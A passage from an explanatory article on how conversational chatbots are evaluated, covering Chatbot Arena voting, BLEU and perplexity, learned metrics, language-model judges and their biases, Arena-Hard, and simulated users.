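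|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112% and a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the site's prompts. Some prompts do recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing word for word in January 2025.

LMArena objects that no person voted in this experiment, so the experiment cannot show how much the model's score on the real leaderboard would rise. The experiment also can't distinguish overfitting from a general improvement in conversation. Real people's prompts may be good training material, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that benefit. A better test would have used conversations from a different public chatbot.

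### Who votes, and on what

Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Arena now describes its visitors as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in their sample.

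Conversations in the original study averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about 70% of votes followed a single exchange. The votes therefore gave little evidence of whether a chatbot repeats itself, forgets what the user said or becomes tiresome, which were among the main complaints about earlier chatbots.

The mixture of prompts affects the ratings because models have different strengths. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a language model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of 587 and 23 points on the rating scale, so the gap between the two models could look large or small depending on what visitors asked.

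Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts met its standard for them.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and it began counting these votes in May. These battles involve longer conversations and harder requests, so the ranking now covers more of what people do with chatbots. But changes in the mix of conversations can move a model's score even if the model stays the same.

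### Rising standards

Visitors can also come to expect more over time, which could explain the Alexa Prize's flat ratings. Chen and colleagues tested this possibility on Arena with 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed since their release.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes both early and late, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Harder prompts explain little of this, because the rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy prompts in English. Individual voters became harsher too, by 1.90 points a month, and people who first voted later were harsher from the start. (The study identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people.)

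Choices between the two models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, within a margin of about 0.25 percentage points a month. This share had fallen in the first months of the study, which began in May 2023, but few people were voting then. Comparisons can therefore remain meaningful while absolute judgements of the same replies become harsher. Across the whole site, models improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

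### Blind comparisons on a company's own traffic

A company can also run blind comparisons on its own users. Before releasing Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, xAI spent two weeks sending a growing share of its traffic to early versions of the model. In blind comparisons with the model then in service, xAI reported, users preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of

400 × log10(0.6478/0.3522) = 106 points

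Arena's visitors also prefer Grok 4.1 to its predecessor. In November 2026 it was 69th on the leaderboard, and Grok 4 was 160th.

In tests like xAI's, people use the chatbot for their own purposes, so the prompts are the ones the company needs to handle well. But these tests compare a model only with others from the same company, and outsiders can't examine the votes. The users have also chosen that company's product already, so people who dislike its style are less likely to take part.

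Interrupting a conversation to ask for a comparison can introduce further biases. In the chats that Arena turned into battles, people favoured the reply on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because those models continued in a familiar style. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, as it does with the effect of style. A company can cancel out the first bias by placing each model on the left half the time. The second could arise even when both models come from the same company, if the older one wrote the earlier replies and users have grown used to its style.

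## Automatic scores and language-model judges compared with people's ratings

Arena needs about 19,000 votes to measure a chatbot's score to within 5 points. Developers often have many versions to compare and can't wait for that many votes, so they look for automatic scores. Self-play scores, off-policy estimates and reward-model win rates have matched people's judgements in some tests and differed widely from them in others. Researchers have also tried more general methods, from counting shared words to prompting another language model to act as the judge.

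### Word overlap

The oldest of these scores come from machine translation. BLEU, introduced in 2002, compares a chatbot's reply with a reference, usually the message a person wrote at that point in a real conversation. It calculates the shares of the reply's single words, word pairs and longer sequences that also appear in the reference, then takes their geometric mean. A penalty lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference.

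*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this fails in conversation. Someone asks a friend what he wants to do tonight, and the friend suggests a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The table gives scores for two other replies, the first from the paper and the second invented, using BLEU-2, the version of BLEU based on single words and pairs of words.

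| Reply | Words in reference | Pairs in reference | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | √(8/9 × 6/8) = 0.82 |

The sensible reply scores zero, while the one that contradicts itself scores 0.82. Overlap works better for translation because the original sentence limits what a good translation can say.

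Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers rate replies to 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale of one to five. Each conversation had five replies: one by a person, one picked at random and three chosen or written by chatbots. BLEU-2 had a rank correlation with the volunteers' ratings of 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" cut the Twitter figure to 0.20, so part of this weak correlation came from text that carries little meaning.

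Scores that compare the meanings of words did no better. Their correlations with people's ratings were about 0.2 on Twitter and not significant on Ubuntu. Inconsistent ratings don't explain these low correlations, because when Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text written by people. It does not score the chatbot's own replies. Suppose a person's message has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

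Google used perplexity to develop Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared perplexity with paid raters' judgements of many versions of the model. Raters talked to each version and marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of the two percentages. The second question was meant to catch evasive chatbots. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%.

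Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in these scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.96. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had the highest score, 72%. (People talking to each other scored 86%.)

This near-perfect relationship holds among similar versions, which learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. They differed mostly in size, design and length of training. Such changes tend to improve many abilities at once, so almost any measure of one ability would have tracked the others. When Adiwardana and colleagues kept the best model but changed how it picked words and blocked repeated replies, its score rose from 72% to 79%. Its perplexity could not have changed, because the underlying model was the same.

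Perplexity is also hard to compare between unrelated chatbots. Models that divide text into different units get different perplexities, and a chatbot that retrieves ready-made replies may have none. RLHF trains a model to write what people prefer instead of what they typically write, so successful training could make perplexity worse.

Sensibleness and specificity also don't measure how enjoyable a chatbot is. XiaoIce scored only 31% on them, although its users averaged 23 turns per conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their test put XiaoIce at a disadvantage, partly because XiaoIce's designers had aimed for long-term engagement.

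### Learned metrics

Other researchers trained models to score dialogue. Most of these metrics are trained without ratings, for example to distinguish real replies from random ones, as CMADE was in its first stage. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on 10 datasets that people had rated. The table shows rank correlations with ratings of single replies for four of the metrics.

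| Metric | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog, older models and people | DailyDialog, newer models | Conversations with Meena and Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GRADE | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DynaEval | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The datasets in the two middle columns draw on the same collection of everyday conversations, yet USR's correlation falls from 0.64 in the first to 0.06 in the second. Replies in the first came from a simple neural network and from people, so many were obviously good or bad, while those in the second came from stronger models and were harder to tell apart. Yeh and colleagues also observe that metrics do best on data similar to what their developers used. For instance, GRADE leads on ConvAI2, which its developers had annotated.

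The ranking of the metrics also changes from one dataset to another. DynaEval is the weakest of the four on ConvAI2 and the strongest on conversations with Meena and Mitsuku, which were among the best chatbots in the study. A published correlation is therefore weak evidence of how a metric will perform on a new chatbot.

### Ranking chatbots and judging conversations

A metric can predict people's ratings of single conversations poorly and still rank chatbots well. On 2,200 conversations with recent chatbots, a metric called FlowScore had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's ratings of each conversation. When Yeh and colleagues averaged the scores for each chatbot, the correlation rose to 0.91.

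A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true quality of a group of chatbots has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A person's rating of a conversation equals the chatbot's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2. The metric's score is the same quality plus a separate error of the same size. Across single conversations, the correlation between ratings and scores is

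0.5² / (0.5² + 1.2²) = 0.15

With averages over 200 conversations per chatbot, the errors shrink and the correlation becomes

0.5² / (0.5² + 1.2²/200) = 0.97

This metric contains no information about which of a chatbot's conversations went well, so a developer could not use it to find the bad ones.

The ranking also becomes unreliable when the chatbots are similar in quality. If the standard deviation of their true quality is 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the correlation between averages falls to 0.26, even with 200 conversations per chatbot. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

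Correlations between rankings also need a reasonable number of chatbots to be informative. Two of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues tested contained only two systems each, so every metric's correlation with people's rankings was either 1 or −1.

### Language-model judges

Since 2023, language-model judges have largely replaced these metrics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of prompt. In the first, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In the second, it scores a single answer. The third adds a correct answer for the judge to check against.

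Language-model judges have biases that can change the result. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and had three models judge each pair twice, swapping the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and an early version of Claude for 24%. When the models were inconsistent, they mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

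To test whether judges prefer longer answers, the team took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded answer better 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 did so twice. Newer judges still have this bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

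For their main comparison with people, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups on subjects such as writing, role-play and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%.

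A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are. If each person picks the majority's answer 89% of the time, two people will agree about 81% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with each of them 89% of the time.

GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes by Chatbot Arena visitors, again excluding ties, and these visitors were judging replies to their own prompts. But many of the comparisons were easy, because the models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. On MT-Bench, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

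### Arena-Hard: matching a public ranking

Arena-Hard, which Singh and colleagues used to test the value of Arena data, aims to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking without voters. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 200,000 of the site's prompts:

1. *Choose the prompts.* GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The team kept 500 high-scoring prompts on 250 topics.
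2. *Compare answers.* A judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders. It writes its own solution first.
3. *Rank the models.* The Bradley-Terry formula turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score. Testing one model costs about $20.

For 20 well-known models, this ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the one from Chatbot Arena's English-language votes. The correlation reached 0.986 when the team compared the ranking with one from votes on hard prompts and adjusted both for length and formatting.

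These figures depend on which model is the judge and which models are evaluated. With the same prompts, the correlation was 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. On a different set of nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) found correlations of 0.86 for Arena-Hard and 0.83 for MT-Bench.

Style can also raise a model's score. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to write in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After the adjustment for style, the detailed version scored slightly lower than the original, 39.8 compared with 41.7.

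The choice of prompts is the biggest obstacle to using these results for open-domain chat. Li and colleagues applied their selection method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's. With 250 randomly chosen WildChat prompts, the correlation was 0.46. Difficult technical questions separate strong models from weak ones, but many people just want to chat. The selection method gives low scores to casual subjects such as flirty text messages, and Arena-Hard leaves out conversations with more than one turn. A high correlation on the remaining prompts doesn't show that a judge can rank chatbots as companions.

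### How recent judges do on conversation

Tests on conversations have given much less consistent results. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored replies in everyday conversations. Its scores correlated above 0.5 with people's judgements of whether a reply had the right meaning and was complete, but only at about 0.35 with their judgements of its intention and style. The test used 50 examples, so where the measured correlation was 0.35, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

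*StoryMI* (2026) found a similar divide in dialogues modelled on therapy. Language-model judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.33 and 0.36 on whether a conversation explored an issue in depth and whether it made progress. The correlations were below 0.1 for empathy, naturalness, coherence and use of the right therapeutic technique. Disagreement between the human raters can't explain all of the low correlations, since they agreed well about technique.

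Language-model judges may therefore miss much of what matters in open-domain chat. In Finch and colleagues' experiment, failures of empathy were among the best predictors of how students rated their conversations.

Two judges may also agree with each other without agreeing with people, so checking one against the other can make a developer too confident in both. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tested healthcare chatbots, two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's ratings. The judges gave nearly everything a high score, while people's ratings varied much more.

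*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), however, reports very high correlations between language-model judges' scores and people's ratings for chatbots that tailor replies to a user's profile. The large differences between studies suggest that reliability depends on the conversations, the question asked and how much the replies vary in quality.

### Problems that only users noticed

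In most of these studies, the raters had not taken part in the conversations. Two studies from 2026 tested whether judges need information that only the user has.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 replies that users had objected to in real conversations and had a model revise each one both with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with the feedback and 26% without it.

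The team then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which revision was better, showing it the user's original request but not the feedback. In the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases may include ties as well as choices of the other revision.

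These percentages depend on another model's judgment of whether a revision fixed the problem. When people checked a sample of its decisions, agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, so they knew what needed fixing. Agreement was 0.81, which makes these results more trustworthy. The judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

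Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model is a poor judge of problems it can't solve. They had the large model judge the small model's revisions of the altered answers. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it had fixed the same error unaided, and 72% when it had needed feedback. This could explain why some earlier studies, which relied on language-model judges, found little benefit in users' follow-up messages.

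The result probably applies to open-domain chat, but the study doesn't measure to what extent. The researchers excluded feedback that reflected only one user's wishes, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe. These wishes matter a lot in chat, and a language-model judge is even less likely to guess them than to spot an error.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a research tool that reads papers a user has chosen, infers the user's interests and writes reports to match. The tool did well in tests with simulated users and language-model judges. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used it. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the tool sometimes overstated a user's expertise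 or proposed too narrow a search.

Four judges then predicted whether these users had been satisfied. They received the same background information as the users, plus a definition of each fault and six examples. None predicted satisfaction significantly better than a rule that always guessed the more common answer.

That rule is harder to beat than it sounds. The test contained two liked items for every disliked one, so always guessing "liked" is right 67% of the time. Suppose a judge flags half of the disliked items and a quarter of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

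(1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.75) / 3 = 67%

It does no better than the rule, although it flags disliked items twice as often as liked ones. The judgments may therefore have contained some useful information, but they were not reliable enough to replace users' ratings.

Balepur and colleagues studied research reports, and their participants were all computer scientists, so the failure rate may be different for casual conversation. A judge would still have the same difficulty of predicting one particular person's reaction. Training it on that person's past ratings might help, and the researchers note that they tested only off-the-shelf models.

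### When a judge matches people and both are wrong

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found much closer agreement. The Amazon researchers tested 25 versions of AI agents that handle customer service for shops and airlines. Language models played the customers, and a program checked whether the agent had completed the task, such as changing a booking correctly. Three people read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfied the customer would be. Satisfaction scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

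But the panel's ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. The correlation was −0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. One agent stopped in the middle of its task and still got 4.6 out of 7. Similarly, among conversations that real users of mathematics tutors rated at least 8 out of 10, 38.7% had ended with a wrong answer.

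The judges did better with different instructions and more evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues gave them the task and the agent's actions, and asked first whether the agent had solved the problem. Of the conversations the judges then approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger sample. Judges that were given only the conversation and rated how it felt did little better than chance. Access to evidence apparently mattered more than the choice of model. Newer models than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are now available, but even a more capable judge can't check a booking without access to it.

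The judges with this extra evidence also ranked the 25 agents well (a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' success rates). But they put the worse agent first in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 1% of pairs with larger differences. The earlier calculation predicts the same weakness for similar chatbots.

The correlation of 0.85 is only somewhat encouraging for open-domain chat. The panel read conversations with simulated customers, and Finch and colleagues found low agreement between people who read a conversation and those who took part in it. The gap between satisfaction and success matters less in a chat about films, which has no task to complete. But users also ask chatbots for facts and advice, and Meta AI's users left hearts on false answers that they believed, so a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would also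 rate such answers highly.

### Simulated users

A language-model judge only evaluates conversations, so a person or program still has to talk to the chatbot. Developers increasingly use simulated users for this, as Williams and colleagues did. Unlike self-play, this allows the user to behave differently from the chatbot.

Simulated users tend to write too much like chatbots. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) hid the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 write a replacement. A judge scored both messages from one to five for how much they resembled a user's writing, based on brevity, informality and the pacing of information. Real messages averaged 4.07 and the imitations 2.94.

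The judge in that test was a language model, but judging how humanlike simulated users seem may be easier than predicting satisfaction. *MirrorBench* (2026) also measures how humanlike simulated users seem, and two kinds of judge score had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with people's assessments across several datasets.

Training can bring a simulated user's ratings closer to those people give. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested this on 909 conversations in which people used a chatbot for mathematics tutoring or document writing, then rated it. The simulators rated the chatbot after each of its replies, and the researchers averaged those ratings. At every model size, the trained simulators matched people's ratings better than models that were only prompted.

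A simulator can judge tutoring or writing help by something concrete, such as whether an explanation solved the problem, but in casual conversation it has to predict whether a person would be amused, bored or annoyed. Its scores can also be misleading if the simulated users always write clear and complete messages, because a chatbot that handles short or vague ones badly will score well until real people use it.
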